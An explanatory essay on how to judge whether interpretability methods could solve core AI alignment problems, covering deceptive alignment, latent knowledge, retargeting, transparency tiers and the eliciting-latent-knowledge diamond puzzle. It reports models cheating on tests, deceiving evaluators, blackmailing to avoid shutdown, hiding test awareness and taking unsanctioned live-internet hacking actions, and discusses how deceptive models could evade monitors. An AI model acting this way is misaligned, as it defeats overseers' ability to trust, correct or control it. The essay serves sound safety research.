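# How to judge early whether an interpretability method could address the core problems of AI alignment

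## What interpretability is and which alignment problems count as core

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Developers don't write a modern AI system's abilities by hand. They design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network, and the finished network can translate or write code without anyone knowing how. AI alignment is a separate field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Developers turn to interpretability for alignment when they can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is aligned and hope to find out by looking inside.

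Many interpretability methods help with ordinary faults in present models. Fewer could help, even in principle, with the core alignment problems, which are the ones that some researchers expect to make ordinary training and testing fail once models are very capable. Funders and researchers usually have to judge whether a new method could help with these problems while the method is immature and the field still disagrees about which problems are core.

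### Reading and changing what a model computes

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and turns the result back into words. The numbers in between are its activations. In a toy network with two neurons, the activations for one word might be (0.5, 0). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, because they carry the content of the processing but nobody can read them directly.

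A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a concept. Researchers found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept each. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer for beginners, shows how two neurons can represent five concepts, with (0.5, 0) standing for "dog" and (1, 0.5) for "apple". The drawback is that "dog" and "heart" active together can look like "apple".

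Sparse autoencoders try to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is the direction of one feature and each f says how strongly that feature is present. The list of features is much longer than x itself, and training penalises any solution that uses more than a few at once. In the two-neuron case, a successful sparse autoencoder would rewrite (1, 0.5) as "apple, strength 1" and set the other four concepts to zero. Nobody tells it which features to look for. A person reads the texts on which each feature is active and supplies the label afterwards.

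To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, such as whether a sentence is in French, collects activations from sentences with and without it, and fits a small classifier. Often a weighted sum w·x + b is enough, with a positive result meaning "French". Such a simple classifier can work because language models represent many features as directions in the space of activations, according to evidence cited in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes detect correlations. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

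Researchers can test how a direction affects a model's behavior by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations or subtracting it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes steering Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active before the second line began. When the researchers subtracted them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The intervention worked only at the line break, which is good evidence that the planning happened there.

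A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer through features for Dallas, which activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used some shortcut reasoning in parallel. To check their explanation, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They drew the circuit on a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, so it is uncertain how faithful the explanation is, meaning how closely it matches the computation that produced the answer. The swap supports the explanation for this prompt. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

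### A fault anyone can check and one that testing cannot reach

The same tools can be used to explain why models invent answers. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, on by default, that makes it say it lacks the information to answer. When a question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature turns this circuit off. Sometimes the feature also fires for a name the model recognises but knows little about, and the model makes something up. The researchers caused this error deliberately by activating the "known answer" features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, and the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

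This problem is simple because anyone can look up the answer. If the researchers have misread the circuit, their repair will not reduce the number of invented answers, and they will find out within about a day.

Suppose one model is honest and will stay honest, while another has different goals but behaves exactly like the first whenever it might be under test. The two produce the same output on every test input, so any score that depends only on outputs is the same for both. Adding tests does not help unless the second model mistakes one for real use. Any usable difference between the two has to lie in their internals, which is why this problem draws people to interpretability. But the problem also makes an interpretability method harder to check, because if the method wrongly labels the second model honest, no test result will contradict the label until the model acts on its different goals.

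Real models are not as perfectly matched as those in the story, and most leave traces. But as in the story, models already recognise tests without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion of being tested, using a method that translates activations into text. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the translations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never voiced it. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. These are rough estimates because the translations sometimes contain invented details, but random invention alone would not produce such a gap between tests and ordinary use. Recognising a test also doesn't mean that a model behaves differently because of it.

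### Five candidates for the list

The second model is an example of deceptive alignment. It behaves well in training and tests because doing so serves different goals that it holds. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, describes how training might produce such a model in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Companies have good commercial reasons to train models on tasks that take a long time to play out, such as running a business, and those tasks reward gathering resources and influence. Enough such training is likely to create agents with lasting goals, and most agents with lasting goals gain by appearing aligned until deployment. From then on, training rewards their good behavior and puts no pressure on the underlying goals. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20 to 25% chance of leading to catastrophe. In late 2025 he still ranked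 it as the most worrying route, and thought that little training of the relevant kind had yet taken place. Ordinary testing may fail to detect deceptive alignment because the model's strategy is to pass the tests.

Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally but need not report. Human trainers reward answers that look right to them, so when they can't check the facts, a model that gives the answer a person would reach scores as well as one that reports what it has worked out. Researchers have also stated this as a formal problem so that they can test proposals on paper. A harmless example shows that asking a model may not reveal how it computed an answer. When someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but Anthropic found that one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. This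 mismatch is not deceit; the model probably learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote.

Ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts a model reasons with and those humans have. Sharkey and colleagues give examples. Image models rely on texture, and recognise an elephant more by its hide than its shape. Some identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used Fourier transforms, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. A model that detects fingers would score perfectly on a test made of anglers' photographs. Similarly, a model's concept of harm could match the human one on every test case but differ elsewhere. There is also some evidence that models have abstract concepts people can recognise. When Anthropic asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages,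 the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and the larger of two models shared more of its features between languages. But these were all human languages, so the result is weak evidence about subjects that a model understands better than people do.

The fourth candidate is the problem of directing a capable system at a goal the developer chooses and getting it to accept limits such as being shut down. Researchers call this acceptance of limits corrigibility. *A central AI alignment problem* (Nate Soares, 2022) illustrates the problem with a task devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system must put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great capability. If the system copies strawberries as asked, someone has managed to direct it, and if it then stops, it accepts limits. Testing the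 system's behavior is not enough to establish its goal, because many different goals would produce the same behavior in the situations tested.

Soares warns that capabilities may generalise further than alignment does, so good behaviour at one level of ability is poor evidence about behaviour at the next. He treats this problem as prior to those of direction and corrigibility.

### The sharp left turn and the first critical try

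Soares expects that at some point a system will begin to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this stage the sharp left turn, and expects alignment to fail there because training pushes a system more strongly towards general competence than towards the goal the developers wanted. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately because they share an underlying logical structure, but a competent system could still pursue many different goals. He also argues that competence undermines earlier safety training. Surviving is useful for almost any goal, so a system that reasons well will find that its trained habit of accepting shutdown gets in the way.

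His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for passing on their genes, and it produced hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction in the abstract, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes.

Soares imagines a developer who trains a system in games and simulations to follow instructions, let operators remove it, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. Everything works, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply, and it keeps its skill in forming accurate beliefs but loses its willingness to be shut down. Soares therefore considers good results on moral questions hardly any evidence of alignment. He concedes that sceptics are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late, since most of the advance warning he expects has already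 come. He adds that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

The argument relies heavily on one historical case, so it is open to the objection that AI is different. Richard Ngo, commenting under the post, points out that any workable solution will exploit some difference between AI and evolution, so the analogy alone cannot separate good proposals from bad ones. He also asks why a system should learn to pursue goals coherently as early as it learns to do science. The two abilities may share a deep structure and still develop at very different times, much as matter and energy are equivalent even though we can't turn energy into large amounts of matter.

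Another difference is that language models learn human notions of good and bad from text, whereas no early hominid had a concept of genetic fitness that evolution could turn into a motive. Soares would answer that understanding a goal is different from adopting it, since a biologist can understand genetic fitness and still use contraception. The disagreement seems to be about whether training can attach a model's motives to a concept it already has, firmly enough to last. Nobody has shown that it can for models far beyond human ability.

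People survive their mistakes with weak systems and learn from them. Yudkowsky argues that alignment must be solved before systems pass some level of capability, because above it the first serious mistake with an unaligned system kills everyone. Running a system at that level is itself the danger, so developers have to train below it and hope that the result carries over. Some failures may not appear below it at all, because a system has no occasion to overpower its makers until it is able to. Waiting does not solve the problem either, since another developer will pass that level. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, and that with unlimited retries researchers would work out within a hundred years which ideas are sound.

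If he is right, an interpretability method would have to interpret correctly the first system for which a misinterpretation would be fatal, after its inventors had tested it only on weaker systems.

### The case for gradual change

Other researchers expect no such cliff. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He was nervous in early 2025 because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and several of the resulting models cheated on coding tests, deceived evaluators, or resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. The trend then reversed. Anthropic tests a model by having a second AI system try to provoke misconduct and a third judge the outcome. On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the May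 models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. A modest amount of new training data reduced one family of failures, which includes the blackmail, to essentially zero.

The models could have improved their scores simply by learning to recognize the tests. To check this, Leike's team identified a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated and removed it. The finished model was both less aware of being evaluated and less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect, though a minor one compared with the overall improvement. This is better evidence than the scores alone, but it comes from one developer's models, and its strength depends on how well Anthropic can measure awareness that a model does not express.

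The gradual view also sets a smaller target. Leike argues that people need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that they can still read its work at that level. They do not need to align a superintelligence themselves. A reader's comment under the essay raises a good objection. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but if copies of one model or closely related models did the research, they would tend to make the same mistakes across the whole field at the same time.

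Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that some people who have worked on AI safety have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and recover, since new models cost too much and improve too smoothly for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

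The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Leike says that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce, and that alignment beyond that point is unsolved. Hubinger observes that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch, often because they wrote their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. The optimists disagree with Soares and Yudkowsky about how much capability will increase between the last model people can check and the first one they cannot. If capability rises smoothly, people will learn most of what they need for the later model by studying the earlier one, but they will not if it jumps.

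The value of interpretability depends on how hard alignment is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible worlds by what it would take to align a transformative system. On the first three levels, training on feedback from humans or other AIs is enough, and interpretability is helpful but not necessary. At level six, systems deceive even when feedback on their behaviour is perfect, so oversight that uses advanced interpretability becomes necessary. At level seven, systems change their internal processes to evade interpretability tools, and the sharp left turn comes just after that. The order is the author's guess, but it suggests that interpretability methods matter most in the middle of the range, and that in harder worlds they would have to help explain in advance how models generalise.

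### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The actions included an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off their cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers could not say at that stage how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

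Anthropic found four related incidents of its own. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

A model that knowingly attacks a real target has a worse fault than one that mistakenly believes the target is fictional, but the logs of the two can look alike. We could tell them apart if we had a trustworthy reading of what the model believed at the time.

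Optimists can fairly point out that all this surfaced in testing, in records people could read, and that the institute contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. AISI also tested four frontier models as coding assistants and confirmed no case of them sabotaging safety research. But Leike's near-zero scores came from one family of staged scenarios, and a later model misbehaved badly in a different setting. AISI itself describes such testing as nascent, because finding out whether a model *will* misbehave is much harder than finding out whether it can. Neither set of incidents amounts to deceptive alignment. The agents went out of bounds while trying to solve a hacking challenge and showed no sign of protecting a long-held goal. The record so far therefore provides almost no evidence about the hardest problems.

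Someone judging a method has to do so without knowing who is right. They can apply six tests to a proposal, and the first two need no experiment.

1. Suppose the method worked perfectly. What could anyone then do about a core problem that they cannot do now? Soares has set three conditions that interpretability would have to meet to be of real help.
2. Does it survive on paper against the worst case, a model whose internals are arranged in the least convenient way?
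3. Would it carry over to more capable models, including ones that use concepts humans lack?
4. How much of the model does it have to explain before its verdict is worth anything?
5. Do its readings stay true once training depends on them, or does the training teach the model to produce reassuring ones?
6. Is there a proxy task, a small and measurable experiment on today's models, whose result would say something about later ones?

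## Asking what a method would deliver if it fully worked

In the grant-success test, the judge assumes that a new interpretability method achieves everything its inventors hope for, then asks which core alignment problem this would solve and what work would remain. Most arguments about new methods are instead about whether they will work.

A probe that detects French with perfect accuracy could sort documents, but it wouldn't make any core problem smaller. A perfect detector of deceptive alignment would help far more, because no test of behaviour can separate an honest model from a perfect imitator. But if it found a deceptive model, its users would still not know how to build an honest one. Both conclusions can be reached in an afternoon without running an experiment.

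Soares applied this kind of test to about a dozen research plans in a follow-up to his essay on the sharp left turn. The follow-up consists of imagined conversations with the plans' proponents, and he warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful. A truthful system would tell us if it were plotting something, so the plan seems to pass easily, but Soares objects that it specifies an outcome without a way to reach it. He argues that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system directed at anything, even making diamonds, and that "truth" is much harder to define than "diamond".

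The test assumes that the method delivers its own output, such as a complete list of features, but not the safety that someone hopes will follow from it. One co-author replied that the truthfulness work was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment, which is fair, and plenty of useful work fails this test.

### Soares's three conditions

Soares thinks that interpretability would solve the hard problems only if three things were true together.

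Interpretability tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts in a system that has already been through the sharp left turn. In one thought experiment, researchers scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. By the time primates appear, the researchers have decoded the visual cortex and can tell roughly what an animal is picturing. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and tools for reading mental pictures are little help in understanding a thought about topology.

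The system's design would also have to let people aim the system at a concept they choose, which understanding alone does not guarantee. Similarly, a historian may know exactly why a country went to war and still find no single decision that, if reversed, would have kept the peace.

Finally, the understanding would have to be deep enough for people to do the aiming in whatever time they have once the first such system exists.

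Soares is sceptical of all three. He still endorses building the tools, and expects them to make some other plan more effective, though nobody has yet produced that plan.

These are conditions for directing a very capable system, which is only one of the candidate core problems. Someone who wants a warning of deceptive alignment needs tools that work on difficult concepts, but doesn't need to be able to direct the system. Soares's standard is right for his own forecast but too high for some others, such as one in which capability rises smoothly. In that case, the tools only have to work on the next model, which will probably resemble the last one.

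### Attacking a problem and routing around it

Eric Drexler has proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which pursues long-term goals of its own. If people could use such services to end the period of danger before anyone built a general system, they would never need to learn how to aim one. Soares calls this routing around the problem. He expects general systems to arrive first, but he is glad somebody is trying.

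Soares contrasts it with John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. If the hypothesis were true and researchers mastered it, they could locate a concept inside an alien mind and track it as that mind changed. Soares regards this as the first step in aiming a system, so he counts the work as an attack on the problem. He nevertheless thinks the hypothesis is wrong in the way that matters.

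He thinks current interpretability work mostly doesn't address the core difficulty, though it might add a little safety if other research dealt with that difficulty. Work that seriously aimed to understand and reshape the first dangerous minds would count as an attempt to address it. He gives such work slightly better odds than natural abstractions, but considers both very unlikely to succeed. In his view, at least nine of the approaches he lists either avoid the problem or assume it away.

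This sorting depends heavily on what one takes the problem to be. Soares's nine include a plan to train a second network to report the first one's latent knowledge. He objects that a system may make its largest gains outside training, as humans did through culture rather than genes, and that the reporting network may then not keep up. A researcher who considers latent knowledge the core problem would say the same plan addresses it directly. It therefore helps to write down the problem before sorting any methods.

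### Four routes from understanding to alignment

An explanation of a network changes nothing until somebody acts on it. There are four main things they could do.

If an interpretability method fully worked, developers could audit a finished model and deploy it only if they found nothing wrong. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, quotes an objection from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. A model that is fine would have been fine without the audit, and if the model is lethal, its developer holds it back and somebody else destroys the world instead. Charlie Steiner, whom Segerie also quotes, adds that retraining with the same method will tend to produce the same fault until someone understands it. Shah's objection assumes a reckless competitor close behind, and there may not always be one. Still, a perfect audit is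 worth much more if failing it stops every developer, or if the audit also comes with a way to repair the model.

Even if a method let auditors read all of a model's current thoughts correctly, they might still fail to detect deceptive alignment. Evan Hubinger has pointed out that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. The model might behave well simply because good behaviour benefits it when someone is watching.

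The second route is to improve the training signal. Ordinary training scores a model's output. With a reading of its reasoning, developers could minimise

L = L_output + λR

where R measures how bad the reasoning looks to the tool and λ sets how much that counts. Hubinger's account of an interpretability pioneer's thinking, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), describes this as feedback on the process as well as the output. At full success, training could reward a model for reporting its latent knowledge. Developers would still have to say what good reasoning looks like, and the reading would have to stay true under the pressure of training.

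Researchers could also use interpretability to explain failures. After a worrying incident, Shah would like to know whether the cause was deceptive alignment, a badly specified task or a fact the model didn't know. But even a perfect diagnosis only helps with failures somebody has noticed, and researchers would still have to fix each one. Segerie accepts that explanations could speed up alignment research, but only if one of the other routes works.

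The last route is to change the model's goals directly. This would deliver the most if it worked, but it also has the most demanding requirements for both the model and the tools.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) observes that alignment researchers tend to describe a complicated training scheme, add that it would work better with great interpretability tools, and then return to the scheme. He argues that with tools that good, one could skip the scheme and edit the AI's goal.

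A search, in this sense, is a process that takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. A route planner is retargetable because the same program can find the way to Seattle or to Sacramento. In symbols,

plan = Search(W, g)

where W is what the system knows about the world and g is its goal. Retargeting leaves W and the search as they are and replaces g with g\*, the system's own concept of something its developers want.

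Wentworth needs two assumptions:

1. Some version of natural abstractions holds, and the system ends up with an internal concept of a suitable target, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends.
2. Training produces a general-purpose search inside the system, and the goal of that search can be swapped.

Given both, the developers find the concept and the search, then rewire the search to point at the concept. He expects they will need to repeat this during training, starting when the search is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system doesn't emerge first. He also suspects that finding the concept will be more like writing the target in the system's internal language than finding it ready-made.

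If this method worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the problem of making the goal a system pursues match the one its developers trained it for. It would leave outer alignment unsolved, the problem of choosing a goal that is safe for a powerful system to pursue. Wentworth wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would be fatal. He likes that it would remove one hard part completely, whereas complicated schemes tend to move the hard part elsewhere.

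Retargeting does very well on the grant-success test, but largely because of what it assumes. Its second assumption is that a very capable system can be aimed, which Soares doubts. Wentworth replies to such worries that if either assumption fails, many rival schemes fail too, and that a system without a general search might not be dangerous. This last point is a guess, since nobody has shown that dangerous abilities require such a search.

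Shah disputed the second assumption in the comments. A model limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the intelligence lies in how it generates them. If its rules of thumb for generating plans are specific to the old goal, they won't produce good plans for a new one. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with a great deal of specialised knowledge about winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

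Wentworth answered that a system can generate rules of thumb automatically by dropping constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance, which is a helpful guide between any two points in it. He also argued that something in people's heads accepts new goals, citing a colleague whose job had included settling neighbours' complaints about a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah then asked about the part that sets the goals. Wentworth said that this outermost call was the one to retarget, and that the search could still set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a trained system could be built this way, but still expected real ones to be more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

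There is a little experimental evidence. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) looked for the part of a small agent that holds its goal, leaving aside which goal to put there. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) then tried to change the goal of an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simple open-ended world. Probes on the agent's activations revealed no more about its goals than its observations did, so it did not appear to represent explicit goals. A cruder method worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on other objectives, then transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of their 5 million parameters into the original, which then did as well as the copies on those objectives. The paper describes what it found as partly retargetable reflexes.

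That kind of transplant requires a donor that has already learned the new goal, so developers can't use it to install a goal they can't train for. The result is evidence against the second assumption for small agents. It is much weaker evidence about large agents, which may benefit more from a general search.

### Hubinger's ladder

Many intermediate achievements lie between today's tools and any of these routes. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) arranges them in eight steps, using three distinctions.

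Best-case transparency means understanding a part of the model that the researcher chooses, while worst-case transparency means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether any part of it is planning to deceive. Finding one such part is enough to answer yes, but answering no requires ruling out every part and every combination of parts.

Researchers can study a finished model, or study the training process to learn why the model turned out as it did. A tool is robust to training if it still gives correct answers after developers have trained a model to satisfy it. Hubinger's highest level adds models that actively try to evade the tools.

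| Rung | What the tools can establish | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How a chosen part works | Finished |
| 2 | Why training produced that part | In training |
| 3 | How a chosen part works, even after training on the tool's answers | Trained on the readings |
| 4 | Whether a property exists anywhere | Finished, not deceptive |
| 5 | Why training produced that property | In training, not deceptive |
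| 6 | Whether a property exists anywhere, even after training on the tool's answers | Trained on the readings, not deceptive |
| 7 | Whether deception is developing | In training, deceptive |
| 8 | Whether training has really removed the deception | Trained on the readings, deceptive |

The order is Hubinger's estimate of difficulty, and he expects progress to be messier than a ladder suggests.

Circuit tracing belongs on rung 1. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model got from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", they explained one computation on one prompt. If everyone could do this reliably for most parts of a model, Hubinger thinks it would help research a lot but solve little directly, because deception could be in the remaining parts or arise from how the understood parts interact.

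Methods for locating facts aim at rung 4. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* searches the whole network for where a model stores a fact. Hubinger counts this as an attempt at a worst-case question, with the limitation that it only covers facts that researchers already have a prompt to elicit. Researchers would not have such a prompt for a hidden goal.

The tools at rung 4 are reliable only on models that aren't deceptive, and they can't detect whether a model is deceptive. Even if they fully worked, they might make it possible to elicit latent knowledge from honest models and still leave the developer unsure whether to believe the answers. Retargeting has the same problem, because editing one search is of limited use if the network contains another that nobody has found.

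Hubinger considers rung 6 the tipping point. Its tools don't work on deceptive models either, but developers could use them to train away something that deception requires before any deception appears. His example is planning far ahead, since a model that doesn't do this has little reason to pretend to cooperate. The approach fails if a model can become deceptive in another way, and he mentions that a short-sighted model might do so by cooperating with future versions of itself.

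He thinks a deceptive model would be harder to counter than the training process, which moves in small steps that researchers could learn to follow. A clever model could simply act aligned until something very strange happens, even if it knew nothing about how the tools work. Rung 8 would give developers whatever kind of model they asked for, but they would still have to decide which kind they wanted.

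### Segerie's critique

Segerie wrote his critique in reply to interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk. He said he had erred on the side of claiming too much. His main complaint was that there is a more direct way to get almost every benefit on the list. For example, regulators who want standards can require tests of dangerous behaviour. He also thought that if a laboratory announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it by prompting the model.

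The grant-success test also needs a comparison with alternatives, because a method's benefit isn't enough if an easier method would deliver it too. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) treats the study of behaviour as a powerful tool in its own right, and lists interpretability as one of several ways to make an AI's thinking visible. Another is to build an agent from opaque components so that the agent as a whole is easier to follow.

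Segerie's strongest criticism is of the plan to list all of a model's features and check each for danger. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could mean that the model is dangerous, or just that it can recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation is probably made up of features for things like the date, its location and what its users need, and a model without those would be much less useful. He argues that danger comes from how features combine, so even a complete and correct list would not show whether the model is safe. He is more positive about retargeting, which he calls a promising quest because it might not require anyone to reverse-engineer the entire model.

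He would rather prevent deception than detect it, by keeping models dependent on reasoning they write in English. He gave a probability of about 60% to the hypothesis that this reasoning will be mostly readable in the first systems that matter, while the researcher who proposed the hypothesis gave it 20%.

Hubinger replied that the alternatives are even harder. A model need not write down its deception in any legible form, and if developers train it not to write such things, it may learn to hide them. Anthropic has since found an unvoiced suspicion of being tested in Claude's activations, which is a counterexample to the claim that behaviour will always show a problem first. The discovery is modest and falls some way short of catching a deceptive model, but prompting alone had not produced it.

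Richard Ngo objected to this style of argument. He said that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thinks alignment researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcomes they want, and too little looking for places where they can get quick feedback from reality. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research, and that researchers have to choose somehow. Another commenter made the related point that physicists could understand perfectly how superconductors work and still fail for decades to design one that is cheap to make.

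Shah takes a middle position. He sees interpretability as a bet on new capacities that other alignment techniques could use, and doesn't try to trace each project to a final benefit. But he likes to try the tools on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail.

I think Segerie is right that funders need this kind of reasoning, and that Ngo is right that it will miss some of the best work. The test suits proposals that researchers already claim will address a core problem, but it is a poor way to judge basic research when they claim only that they will learn something.

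### Grand aims with no path

Anyone can pass this test by proposing something ambitious enough. A proposal to "understand everything about a model and rewrite its goals" beats a working probe every time, even if it doesn't include a first step. A method's value depends on both its chance of success and what success would bring, and the test measures only the second.

Soares wants more attempts on the hard problem and does not ask for much confidence in any one of them. He would be encouraged by around a hundred fairly independent attempts. If each had a 2% chance of success, a number chosen only for illustration, and they really were independent, a hundred attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success, while four would give about 8%. But if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, for instance that models share our concepts, the hundred may be little more likely to produce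 a success than the four.

Assuming that a method fully works is also misleading because it leaves out what the method is worth when it only partly succeeds. Shah raised this objection to retargeting. In a debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, even a crude tool could help one of them show that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use a tool that crude. It looks better than debate if we assume full success, but worse with the tools people are likely to have for some time.

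A judge can correct for both errors by asking the proposers for two more things. The first is the next result they expect, stated so that it could turn out false. For retargeting, that might be a small agent that pursues a new goal after an edit to a located goal, with no donor trained on the new one. The second is what a developer could safely do with the method if it only partly worked, for example if it found most of a model's goals but missed one, or read the model's reasoning correctly nine times in ten. Such a method would still be quite useful for a monitor that sends suspicious cases to a human, but probably useless for making a single edit to the goals of a system that nobody can correct afterwards.

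## Testing a method on paper against the worst case

Researchers can sometimes discover before building anything that a method can't work, even if it would achieve a great deal if it did. They imagine an AI system that could exist, describe how it reasons internally, and ask whether the method would give the right answer about it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, built its research around this approach.

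### Propose, break, repair

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the procedure as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train a model. The breaker describes a case in which it might fail, and the builder says what the training should produce in that case. The breaker then looks for a bad outcome the same training could produce instead. The builder may answer that the case contradicts itself, or that training would produce the good outcome. If neither answer holds up, the builder must repair the proposal or think of another.

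The breaker's case only has to be possible, not likely. But if the proposal is meant to make an AI answer questions honestly, the breaker must argue that the AI understood the question, worked out the right answer, and gave a different one that is plainly wrong, so a dispute about whether a badly chipped diamond is still a diamond doesn't count.

The procedure is quick because one counterexample often defeats a whole family of proposals, and the players fill in details only when the result depends on them. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also study failures that present models are too weak to show. They fear that a strategy will work until models reach about human level and break down soon afterwards, when there is little time to find another.

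The procedure can't show that a method will fail in practice or that it is safe. The model the breaker describes may never exist, and a proposal that survives has withstood only the cases people thought of. The procedure's inventors would regard such a proposal as ready for experiments.

### The guarded diamond

The centre's main puzzle is how to get an AI to report its latent knowledge. In its example, an AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owners can't follow what the AI does with them, but they can watch the room through a camera.

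The AI uses a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible plan and predicts the video that will follow. The AI searches many plans and carries out one whose predicted video people would like. Some plans with such a video keep the diamond safe, but in others the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake picture of it. The owners could install more cameras, but a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools all of them.

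To predict the fake picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The owners therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Let v be the video so far, a the plan, z everything the predictor has worked out, and v′ the video it predicts. Training could produce either of two reporters:

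- The direct translator computes T(z). It finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator computes H(v, a, v′). It works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, then reports which of the three places contains it. The human simulator only determines whether the video would convince a person, without looking for the diamond.

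The people who supply the training answers see only v, a and v′, so every answer they give equals H(v, a, v′). In simple cases they are right, so their answers also equal T(z). Both reporters therefore get every training question right and have the same loss. The reporters' answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases. If people make a few mistakes in the simple cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

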